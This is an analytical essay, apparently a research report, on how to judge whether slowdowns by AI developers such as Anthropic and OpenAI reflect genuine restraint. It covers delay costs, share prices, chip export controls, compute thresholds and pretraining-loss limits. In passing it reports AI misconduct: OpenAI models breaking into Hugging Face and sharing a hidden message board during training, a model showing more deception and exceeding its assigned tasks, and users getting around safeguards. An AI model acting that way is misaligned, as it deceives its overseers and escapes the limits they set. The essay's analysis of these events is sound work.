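Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead, and roughly an eighth to a quarter of a lead of 6 to 12 months. But Anthropic loses the full six weeks only if its rivals don't slow down and the later start brings no benefits.

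If algorithmic progress triples the efficiency of training methods each year, as Epoch AI estimated, they become 3^(6/52) ≈ 1.14 times as efficient in six weeks. A training run that Anthropic postponed by six weeks could therefore produce a better model from the same compute, provided that the company's research on methods continued during the wait.

The revenue at stake is easier to put in proportion. Anthropic took in about $16.8 billion in the third quarter. Suppose the next model would raise that by 20%, and that it arrives six weeks late:

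0.2 × $16.8 billion × 6/13 ≈ $1.6 billion

Anthropic's market value was around $1.3 trillion at the time of the essay. If a reputation for caution raised that value by just 0.12%, the gain would cover the lost revenue, so the delay could easily be profitable even for a company that placed no value on the added safety. But the delay could cost many times more than that revenue if a competitor used the six weeks to win customers permanently. Outsiders can't rule out either case, so they can't treat the delay as proof of sincerity.

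The staff transfers may be better evidence. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. The second group alone is about 2% of its roughly 5,300 employees, and probably a larger share of the people who make models more capable. The company could hardly fake transfers on this scale, because hundreds of colleagues would notice. But a pretraining team has less to do while its run is on hold, so lending some of its members disrupts less work than usual. If they are still doing safety work long after the run begins, the transfers will be stronger evidence of restraint.

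Much of the security work will also pay for itself. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and the secure clusters will protect every later model. In CSET's terms, these costs are closer to reducible than to sunk, because a company recovers the money by doing what it would want to do anyway, whether or not it slows down again.

### Why the share price says little

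Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay and closed at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. There are several reasons not to conclude from this that investors thought the delay cost nothing, or that they didn't believe in it.

The shares joined a set of MSCI's global indexes at the close of that day. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* explained that funds tracking an index have to buy any stock added to it. These purchases often raise the stock's price, but SpaceX fell nearly 7% on the day it joined the Nasdaq 100, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026).

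The share price also swung widely without any news about pacing. It touched $73.85 on 25 November, according to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026). By the last close before the essay, it had recovered to $91.88, a rise of 24%. It gained another 8.3% on 3 December. An investor couldn't detect the effect of losing $1.6 billion in revenue among swings of this size. For a company worth more than $1 trillion, a 15.9% rise adds at least $159 billion, about 100 times the lost revenue.

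Investors had known about the delay since October, so a price that reflected public information should already have included most of its cost. The essay added the longer estimate and the alignment work, but it also contained good commercial news. Amodei wrote that Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software with its own, and Mynavi News reported that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day. Some buyers of Anthropic may have been reacting to the commercial news.

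In September, investors had been skeptical that any slowdown would follow. The asset manager Invesco expected the first pacing essay to cause only a brief upset. It noted that Anthropic had not changed its investment plans and that growing use of existing models could keep up demand for compute. When the market stays calm, prices alone therefore don't show whether investors doubt the slowdown will happen or don't expect it to hurt profits.

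### The models Anthropic held back

Anthropic had delayed releases before it delayed a training run. It finished the first Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back for more safety testing. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* said the decision had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and reported that many people in AI safety took it as a sign of commitment. CSET counted it as an installment cost. But the estimate of billions relies on hindsight, because hardly anyone in the summer of 2022 knew how much a chatbot would be worth. The delay is a strong signal of commitment only if Anthropic expected to give up a lot by waiting.

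By 2026, Anthropic knew far more about what it could lose by delaying a release. On 7 April it published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, without releasing the model to the public. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* says selected technology companies received access through a program called Project Glasswing so they could strengthen their defenses before attackers had similar tools. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead.

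The product was probably ready, because the partners were already using the model. Its abilities also seem to have been real. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* found the cautious rollout justified, and noted that users apparently got around the safeguards soon after the wider release. Of all the delays that Anthropic has described as its own choice, this one is the most likely to have required a large sacrifice.

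A shortage of compute may still have contributed. Anthropic was rationing its customers' use of Claude that spring, and a large new model would have added to the load. It agreed to rent Colossus 1 in May and ended the hold in June. Nobody has shown that the two were connected, but a company short of chips might have followed the same timetable. Amodei acknowledged that critics could find an ulterior motive for each of the costly decisions he listed, including Mythos. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz rejected the idea of nefarious schemes and accepted that the decisions had been expensive, but he thought that other legitimate considerations had left the company little choice in several cases.

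Even if the hold was entirely voluntary, it restricted customers' access rather than development. The same applies to the newer models whose general release Anthropic had put on hold by the end of November. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* attributed those postponements to safeguards that were not yet strong enough to prevent misuse. Amodei spoke of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic can argue that a model without adequate safeguards is unfinished, like a car without working brakes. The delay counts as restraint only if the company would have earned more by selling the model as it was, even after accounting for lawsuits and lost trust.

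### The 14-day wait

Anthropic also promises that, for 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for work meant to make later models more capable. Security and safety research are exempt. Amodei calls this an experiment and wants the law to require a delay of 60 to 90 days.

This delay is the clearest case of deliberate restraint, because the model works, the chips are running and no customer is waiting for a missing feature. It also slows research very little, because researchers carry on with the previous model. If the new model would make them 20% faster, then in 14 days with the old one they do the work of 14 / 1.2 ≈ 11.7 days with the new one, so Anthropic loses about 2.3 days of progress. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the loss would be 10 to 15 days. The loss would rise steeply if each new model sped up research much more than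 the last, which is the situation that worries Amodei. If a new model doubled research speed, a 14-day wait would lose seven days of progress.

The wait is an even smaller sacrifice if Anthropic would have spent part of it testing the model anyway. Outsiders can't check whether the company keeps to it, and Anthropic decides what counts as capability research and what counts as safety research. The distinction is often unclear. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably serves safety and also makes the model more useful. Tech Trenches objected that nobody has committed to logging which jobs use the new model during the 14 days. Such a log would make compliance far harder to fake, and it would be little trouble for a company that was keeping its promise.

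### OpenAI's pause and its shelved model

OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The timing makes it unlikely that a shortage of chips or money caused the pause.

But the incident had also exposed a fault in the training itself. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi described how OpenAI had spent months training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and discovered this only after the break-in. Self-interest alone would have been reason to pause, because continuing would have meant using compute on models that OpenAI might have to retrain. The two-week pause was therefore at least partly a repair. OpenAI's longer hold on its largest planned run is better evidence of restraint if the company had the chips and a working training process by then, but it has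 not published enough for outsiders to know whether it did.

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is similarly ambiguous. On 28 September, the company halted the model's rollout after its own researchers raised safety concerns. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI said it had to balance greater capability against unauthorized behavior. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had shown more deception and more trouble staying within its assigned tasks.

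An agent that exceeds its instructions is both dangerous and a bad product, because a business that gives it access to email and accounts may never buy another. OpenAI might have withdrawn the model for commercial reasons alone, and it released its next one, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. However, developers have often released models with known faults and corrected them later, and a company under heavy competitive pressure could have done so again. OpenAI probably gave up some early revenue, but without its test results an outsider can't tell how much of that a purely commercial company would also have given up.

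### Reasons to misdescribe a delay

A company with a late model can avoid embarrassment, and even win admiration, by saying it delayed out of caution. Altman gave a small example of how easily caution can be offered as the reason for a delay that may have been unavoidable. In September he said that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026 because the timing would be unwise "given everything happening with safety". Hindustan Times pointed out that OpenAI had already indicated it was unlikely to be ready before 2027. He may have meant what he said about safety, but OpenAI gave up little by waiting if it couldn't have listed in 2026 anyway.

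Companies also delay models for ordinary reasons. In 2024, Anthropic promised Claude 3.5 Opus by the end of the year, then quietly removed the date. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* described competing explanations. Bloomberg had reported disappointing results at several developers, while SemiAnalysis wrote that the model worked well but was more useful for improving a smaller, cheaper one. Nobody called the delay a safety measure, but in the climate of late 2026, a company in the same position would have been much more tempted to.

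A reputation for caution also helps with hiring. Amodei wrote that many of Anthropic's recruits had joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. He offered this as a way to spread good practices, and it may well work. But the hiring advantage also makes looking careful worth money to Anthropic, which raises B and makes any announcement a weaker signal.

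Companies may also understate their restraint when they address investors. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in its filing, and tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible. Shareholders might pay less for a company that could halt its best product at any time, and a firm promise of caution could lead to lawsuits if the company later broke it. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the filing described release decisions as judgment calls, which leaves the company free to release a model or delay it. Some real restraint may therefore go unannounced, or appear in the accounts as a security project. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that companies may judge the costs of a signal differently from governments, and that some signals are unintentional.

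An observer can allow for these incentives by weighing the same claim differently in each setting. Suppose the initial probability of restraint is 10%, as in the earlier calculation. In a public essay, a developer that had held back might describe its delay as a choice 90% of the time, and one that was late for other reasons might do so 45% of the time. The claim would then raise the probability of restraint to 18%. In a prospectus, the restrained developer might make the claim only 60% of the time, and legal risk might reduce the late developer's rate much more, to 15%. The claim would then raise the probability to 31%.

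## Slowdowns that governments impose

When a developer slows down because of a government order, observers learn nothing about its own intentions, but compute and release data alone can make the slowdown look voluntary. Government action does give observers one advantage, because laws and orders take effect on a known date and have a defined scope, often with exemptions, so they affect only some companies.

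### Comparing affected and unaffected developers

Economists use these features in a method called difference-in-differences. They compare the change at companies that a rule covers with the change over the same period at companies that it doesn't. For growth rates, the calculation is

effect = (affected growth after / affected growth before) / (unaffected growth after / unaffected growth before)

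Suppose an affected developer's compute was tripling every year but grows only 1.5-fold in the year after a new rule. Over the same period, an unaffected developer's annual growth falls from 3-fold to 2.5-fold, perhaps because chips are scarce everywhere. Dividing the affected developer's change by the unaffected developer's change gives (1.5 / 3) / (2.5 / 3) = 0.6. The rule therefore cut the affected developer's growth factor by 40%, rather than the 50% calculated from that developer's figures alone.

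The answer is right only if both developers would have slowed by the same proportion without the rule. That is doubtful when one is American and the other Chinese, because they have different customers, funding and suppliers.

Companies also see many rules coming and can buy chips early. Suppose a developer normally buys 100 chips a quarter, but buys 150 in the quarter before a licensing rule takes effect and 50 in the quarter after. Its purchases have fallen by two-thirds, yet over the two quarters it has bought as many chips as it would have without the rule. The rule will limit the developer's computing power only once its stockpile is too small or too old for its needs.

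The unaffected company may get the chips that the affected one loses, in which case comparing the two exaggerates the effect of the rule. Comparing a developer with a rival exaggerates the developer's restraint in the same way if the rival rents the chips that the developer gives up.

### Chip controls on Chinese developers

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but the limits had little effect for a year because Nvidia designed the H800 chip to comply with them. Heim and Huang, in *DeepSeek*, wrote that the H800 performed about as well as the H100 for DeepSeek's work, and that real restrictions began only when the United States tightened the rules in October 2023. Even then, Chinese data centers kept running the chips they already had. Heim and Huang expected the controls to hurt when those centers needed to upgrade or expand. A comparison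 of the years before and after 2022 would have missed most of these delays.

When the shortage appeared, it affected customers more than training. Moonshot, a Beijing developer, released its Kimi K2 model in July 2025. The model had excellent test scores, but Moonshot had to acknowledge that the service was very slow. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* relayed a report that DeepSeek had delayed a launch to avoid the same problem. If DeepSeek had called the delay a precaution, outsiders would have had trouble disproving it.

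Chinese companies also found ways around the controls. As chip demand fell in China, it rose in neighboring countries, where data centers rented computing power to Chinese customers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Chip shipments to Malaysia rose 366% in 2025, and Tom's Hardware (2026) suggested that purchases by Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries might explain the increase. Former State Department official Chris McGuire said such subsidiaries had been buying Nvidia's newest chips "very likely at scale" after Washington stopped enforcing one of its rules in May 2025. A year later, the US export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), made clear that these sales needed a license. But The Standard's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* noted that data centers could keep using the chips they had. Anyone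 who counted only chips shipped to China would have greatly overestimated how much compute Chinese developers had lost.

The export controls have loosened at times as well as tightened. In January 2026, BIS began considering sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, a looser policy than before (BIS, 2026). So many changes in both directions make it hard to find a long period under one set of rules to compare with another.

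The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is aimed at rented compute. Suppliers now need a license to send controlled chips to any data center in the world that gives a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data center or to several that share workloads. It is equivalent to about 750 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier, those chips would perform

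750 × (5 × 10^14) × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP a year

A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than eight years. A Chinese developer could apparently still rent several separate sites below the limit, which would be useful for experiments and serving customers but not for one large run. It also cannot hire a foreign company to do the training, because the rule also covers remote access used to train models for Chinese companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

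Even this rule has no clear starting date. Data centers that already served Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a license. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS now maintains that renting to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, so a cautious data center owner may have stopped before November.

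Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents its training compute and prefers foreign providers. It released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. A person who knows its operations told Reuters that Moonshot expects the usual six months between releases to become 12 or more if it loses all its foreign compute, and that its next flagship, Kimi K4, might slip to the middle of 2027 (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Business Times, 2026). This is one anonymous source's forecast of the worst case, and BIS may still grant some licenses. But because the forecast was made before any delay, it gives observers an explanation unrelated to caution if Kimi K4 is late.

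The same report describes another cause of delay that was already in effect. Anthropic and OpenAI have been making it harder for Chinese developers to distill their models, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5 partly because of these safeguards. Another anonymous source said the safeguards had slowed Moonshot too. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the effects of both the safeguards and the chip rule to the chip rule alone.

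Differences among Chinese developers may help to separate the possible causes of a slowdown. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), said that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on foreign data centers, while others train on a mix of Nvidia and Chinese chips. If the curbs are the main cause, Moonshot and Alibaba should slow down more than the others. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the distillation safeguards would mostly affect updates to existing models in the near term, while losing rented compute would affect the large pretraining runs behind new flagships. So a developer whose updates arrive on time but whose flagship is late is more likely to be short of compute.

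Release dates are a crude measure of slowdowns. While GLM-5.5 was late, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model a quarter of the size. Moonshot could likewise keep its six-month schedule by releasing an improved K3 in January, and a chart of release dates would show no slowdown.

### The June 2026 order

The order that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is much easier to date. It arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic could comply only by disabling both for everyone. Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) reported that Fable had been widely available for less than a week. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began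 restoring access the next day.

Those 19 days are not evidence of restraint by Anthropic, because the government's order bound the company whether or not it wanted the delay. Anthropic objected publicly, arguing that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases if the government applied it to everyone, though a developer that secretly welcomed the delay could have objected too.

The order slowed a release but probably had little effect on development. The AI commentator Andrew Curran, quoted in thezvi's *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, argued that such interventions limit how fast developers can release models but not how fast they can train them. That is mostly right, but the ban on foreign nationals covered Anthropic's own employees, so some researchers may have lost a tool they used to build the next model. Outsiders can't tell how much work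 this disrupted.

OpenAI, which had similar products and no such order, could serve as a comparison for less than two weeks. On 25 June, news broke that the government had asked it to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from this that Washington was not singling out Anthropic. Even during those two weeks, some of Fable's customers may have switched to OpenAI, which would have made the order look more damaging than it was. Anthropic's other models, which stayed available, are a poor comparison for the same reason.

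OpenAI's delay is also harder to classify, because the government requested it rather than ordering it. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quoted Altman saying that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked the government picking the customers. OpenAI might have tested GPT-5.6 for a week or two anyway. Only the delay beyond that counts as imposed, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how long that part was.

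Later delays may be even harder to attribute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on the release of future models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In August, the administration reportedly completed a framework for reviewing frontier models but kept it secret. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) called the framework "voluntary" in name only. If a developer holds a model back while officials review it, the developer can call the delay its own decision, and officials can say they required nothing. An observer cannot check either account without the framework's text or the dates of each review. This makes any release delay after June 2026 weaker evidence that a developer chose restraint, including the delays that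 Anthropic attributed to its safeguards. It matters less for postponed training, because the known interventions all concerned access to finished models.

### Local limits on data centers

Local governments can also slow AI without meaning to. They may refuse a data center because residents fear higher electricity bills or object to the noise, water use or loss of farmland. A council that rejects a site for these reasons is not taking a position on AI risk, and the developer that hoped to rent the site has not chosen to slow down.

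One plan, summarized by Broadband Breakfast, would end automatic local approval for data centers using more than 25 megawatts. With chips as efficient as those at Amazon's Indiana site, 25 megawatts would support about 16,000 H100 equivalents. Any site large enough for frontier training would need separate approval under it, while many ordinary data centers would not.

A county's refusal to approve a data center affects compute only from when the site would have opened, which may be two years later. Even then, it may not reduce total compute, because the builder can go to another county. Comparing the two counties would count the same data center twice, as a loss in one and a gain in the other. A better method is to follow each project from its first application and record whether the builder moved it, shrank it or gave up. If most projects restart elsewhere after a few months, local opposition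 explains some delays but not a lasting fall in national growth.

### Models just below a threshold

Some laws apply only to models that used more than a certain amount of training compute. A developer can avoid such a law by staying just below the threshold, much as some taxpayers report incomes just below the point where a higher rate begins. Economists look for this behavior with a bunching test. They estimate how many cases a smooth distribution would put in a narrow band below the threshold, and compare that with the number they observe:

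excess = observed models in the band − expected models in the band

If developers shrank their models to avoid the law, there should also be a gap just above the threshold.

Chips are a clear example because manufacturers publish their specifications. The H800 fell just within the 2022 limits, and the reason was obvious without statistical analysis. Under the November 2026 rule, an observer could look for the same pattern in rental contracts for slightly fewer than 750 H100s.

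The effect of regulation on model training is hard to detect from compute trends. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and its developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains that the developer can try to show that its model poses no such risk. Developers therefore have less reason to stay below the threshold. The largest developers passed it years ago and could hardly compete below it, so any cluster of models just under 10^25 FLOP would come mostly from smaller companies and reveal little about the frontier.

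California's law on frontier AI sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which is closer to the training compute of the models that matter here. A 2023 US executive order used the same threshold, as did a January 2025 rule on exporting model weights, described in Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). An excess of models just below 10^26 FLOP could therefore be a response to any of the three, depending on when each developer planned its model.

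Published work on these thresholds mostly counts or forecasts the models above them, and a bunching test of either threshold is hard to find. There may not be enough models yet for a good test. As of April 2025, about 30 public models exceeded 10^25 FLOP and two exceeded 10^26, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). If a smooth distribution would put four models in the band below 10^26, chance alone would produce eight or more about 5% of the time, so the count would have to double before it suggested bunching. The test should become more powerful, since the same paper's median forecast is 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028.

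Errors in the estimates may be a bigger obstacle. Suppose developers stop at 9 × 10^25 FLOP to stay below the law's threshold, and outsiders' estimates are typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, only about 36% of the estimates will fall between half the threshold and the threshold. About 44% will fall above it, so those developers will appear not to have avoided the law. The data also omit many models. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP in 2025, but only 156 were notable enough for its main dataset. As frontier models use more compute, the dataset will increasingly leave out models near 10^25 FLOP.

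Better methods can also produce a cluster of models below the 10^26 FLOP threshold, even without a law. If the most profitable model of a given year needs about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, many developers will choose that size. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, but many used considerably less, which avoiding the threshold would not explain.

Whether the cluster moves over time can show if the law or commercial choice caused it. The best commercial size changes from year to year, while *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the EU threshold has stayed fixed as frontier training compute doubled about every six months. A cluster that stays at the threshold for several years probably results from the law. The paper also relays a recommendation to raise the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. If the EU did that, a cluster caused by the law should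 disappear from 10^25.

Even a clear excess of models below a legal threshold would not be evidence of deliberate restraint. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to get frontier capabilities from a model below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute when the model answers questions. A developer that does any of these avoids a legal duty, perhaps without slowing its progress at all.

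### Inherited slowdowns

A decision in one country can also slow developers in another, even when it is not aimed at them. Chinese developers learn a great deal from American ones, so if American models stop improving or stay private, Chinese progress may slow too, without any decision by Chinese developers or Beijing to slow it.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. The larger figure builds on an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, which found that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. The institute estimated that this advantage is worth about 13 months, based on how capabilities have grown with compute. This is plausible, because if training compute grows fivefold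 a year and better methods add another factor of three, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and a 16-fold advantage equals just over a year of growth.

The institute estimated that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. It had little direct evidence, but other estimates are broadly similar, though they vary fairly widely. ChinaTalk thinks the benefit of following is somewhat larger, because Chinese developers can also buy training data more cheaply a few months later, copy proven methods, and pick up ideas from published research and gossip.

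Suppose all American developers hold their new models for an extra six months. Curran expected Chinese models to start closing the gap immediately. ChinaTalk expects the true gap to hold steady or widen, because Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from. Both could be right at different times. Chinese developers would at first keep learning from models already on the market, and the gap between released models could shrink from seven months toward one. Their progress would slow later, when they had little left to copy. An observer who forgot the earlier American delay might then mistake the Chinese slowdown for a policy of restraint in Beijing.

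The effect would be smaller if only one company held back, because Chinese developers could distill other companies' models. Moonshot has already begun distilling models from Google and Meta as Anthropic's and OpenAI's have become harder to use. The effect would also be smaller if safeguards against distillation worked very well, since Chinese developers would then lose less from an American delay. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data available to distillers by 90% to 99%, but it also expects attackers to find ways around them.

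Electricity is an unlikely explanation for a Chinese slowdown. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, argues that China has plenty of power and is limited by advanced chips and memory. The effects of the chip rule, the distillation safeguards and an American delay are harder to separate, because all three could affect Chinese developers in 2027. A slowdown caused by the American delay should follow it by some months and be worst for the developers that distill the most, whether or not they rent compute abroad.

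Chinese developers are also a poor comparison group for measuring American restraint because they inherit part of the American slowdown. If American developers gave up four months of progress and Chinese developers lost two as a result, a comparison between the two countries would show only two months of restraint.

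## What data from inside the companies can show

A developer knows exactly how much compute it uses for training and how it allocates its chips, while outsiders can only estimate both. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published some of these internal measurements, and Anthropic let outside researchers examine many more.

### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training. The model works through the text one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

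L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave the i-th token. L is also called log-perplexity, because perplexity is e^L. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開、2027年の技術革新ラッシュを見据え開発制限を提唱* explains that a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1, and a model that has narrowed the next token down to ten equally likely candidates has a perplexity of 10. If a model gives the right token a 50% chance every time, its perplexity is 2 and its loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

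On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI measured the losses on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. With natural logarithms, the typical probability they gave to the right token rose from 37% to 40%. A later model with a loss of about 0.76, or a probability of 47%, began to solve open mathematics problems that OpenAI had been giving its models for over a year.

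*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham 2026, for METR) fits two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI would have needed four and a half years to reduce its loss from 0.80 to 0.70 at the earlier rate, but would need less than eight months at the later one.

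OpenAI's disappointing training runs before GPT-4.5 show that it had been trying to go beyond GPT-4's level. On the LessWrong forum, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, called it basically common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Anyone who had seen only the earlier figures might have concluded that OpenAI was holding back, since the 2023 open letter had asked developers to stop at GPT-4's level and, as Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out, GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older.

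The same failure may explain why loss then fell so fast. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems around March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and had plenty of chips for a few larger runs. OpenAI similarly attributed the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to AI doing the research, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Cotra and colleagues discussed how to interpret the acceleration and what further data would help, but gw criticized them for leaving out the failed runs. The published losses can't show how much each factor contributed, because more compute, better methods and better data all lower the loss. Outsiders would need at least the training compute of each model to begin separating these effects.

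If gw is right, the steep decline in loss will end when OpenAI has caught up, perhaps in 2027, soon after its chief scientist called for limits. The slowdown would look like restraint to anyone who treated the 2026 rate as normal. Starting from a loss of 0.75, a year at the steeper rate would bring the loss to about 0.59, and a year at the earlier rate would bring it to about 0.73. An unrestrained developer could plausibly end up anywhere in that range.

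Some of the flat stretch may also come from how OpenAI measured it. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape was an artifact. Mowshowitz doubted that, but noted that OpenAI admitted to having little held-out data. He also relayed a concern that the figures might not correct for GPT-4o's new way of splitting text into tokens. If the new method split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to about 0.86 on the old scale, and the improvement since GPT-4 would be 0.05 instead of 0.006.

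Cotra and colleagues plotted each model by its release date, which can also make progress appear to slow. Suppose a developer releases two models six months apart, and the second has a loss 0.08 lower, a decline of 0.16 a year. If the developer holds back the second model for another six months of safety tests, the chart shows a decline of only 0.08 a year, even though pretraining went just as fast. Dating each model by the end of its pretraining would avoid this.

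Loss also has a floor, because no model can predict every token. OpenAI acknowledges that it doesn't know where the floor is, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of the loss above the floor. With a floor of 0.50, a tenfold increase lowers a model's loss from 0.80 to 0.74. With a floor of 0.65, it lowers the loss only to 0.77. An outsider who sees loss fall from 0.80 to 0.77 can't tell whether the developer used ten times as much compute and the floor is 0.65, or only about three times as much and the floor is 0.50.

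### Should developers agree on a loss limit?

Pachocki published the losses partly to argue for common limits. Developers would commit not to go below a certain loss until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. His example was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The limits would also use other measurements, which he did not specify.

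His main argument is that loss remains useful when other tests don't. A benchmark that was hard for GPT-4 is a poor measure of a model released three years later. Developers also can't test for abilities they don't expect. According to OpenAI, it was not at all clear in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki expects more abilities to appear at losses between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

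He also thinks that AI systems could find a great many improvements to pretraining as soon as 2027. A developer could use them to build a far more capable model without exceeding a limit on training compute. A loss limit would still apply, because it restricts the result of pretraining, however the developer achieves it.

Such a limit would also make restraint easier to recognize. If a developer had promised to stop at 0.70 and trained model after model at 0.70 while rivals without a limit reached 0.65, a chip shortage probably wouldn't be the reason it had stopped there. But the promise would not affect the developer's progress until it got close to 0.70. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted that Pachocki had not set a first limit or a date.

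On 4 December, Kaplan replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's own loss curve, which also falls over time. He welcomed OpenAI's disclosure but argued that loss alone would make a poor limit, because reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. He compared the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as IT之家 reported:

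| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. A developer could therefore keep to a loss limit for a year or more while its products got much better.

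Pachocki's good answer to the GPT-4.5 example is that pretraining creates abilities that developers bring out later, so loss measures what a model could become. GPT-4.5 would probably have beaten o3 if OpenAI had given it the same reinforcement learning. If a limit is meant to act before dangerous abilities appear, stopping GPT-4.5 first might have been correct. But the models that developers actually finish also matter, and a loss limit would have let the strongest of these four through. An additional limit on capability scores, set at 145 for example, would have caught it.

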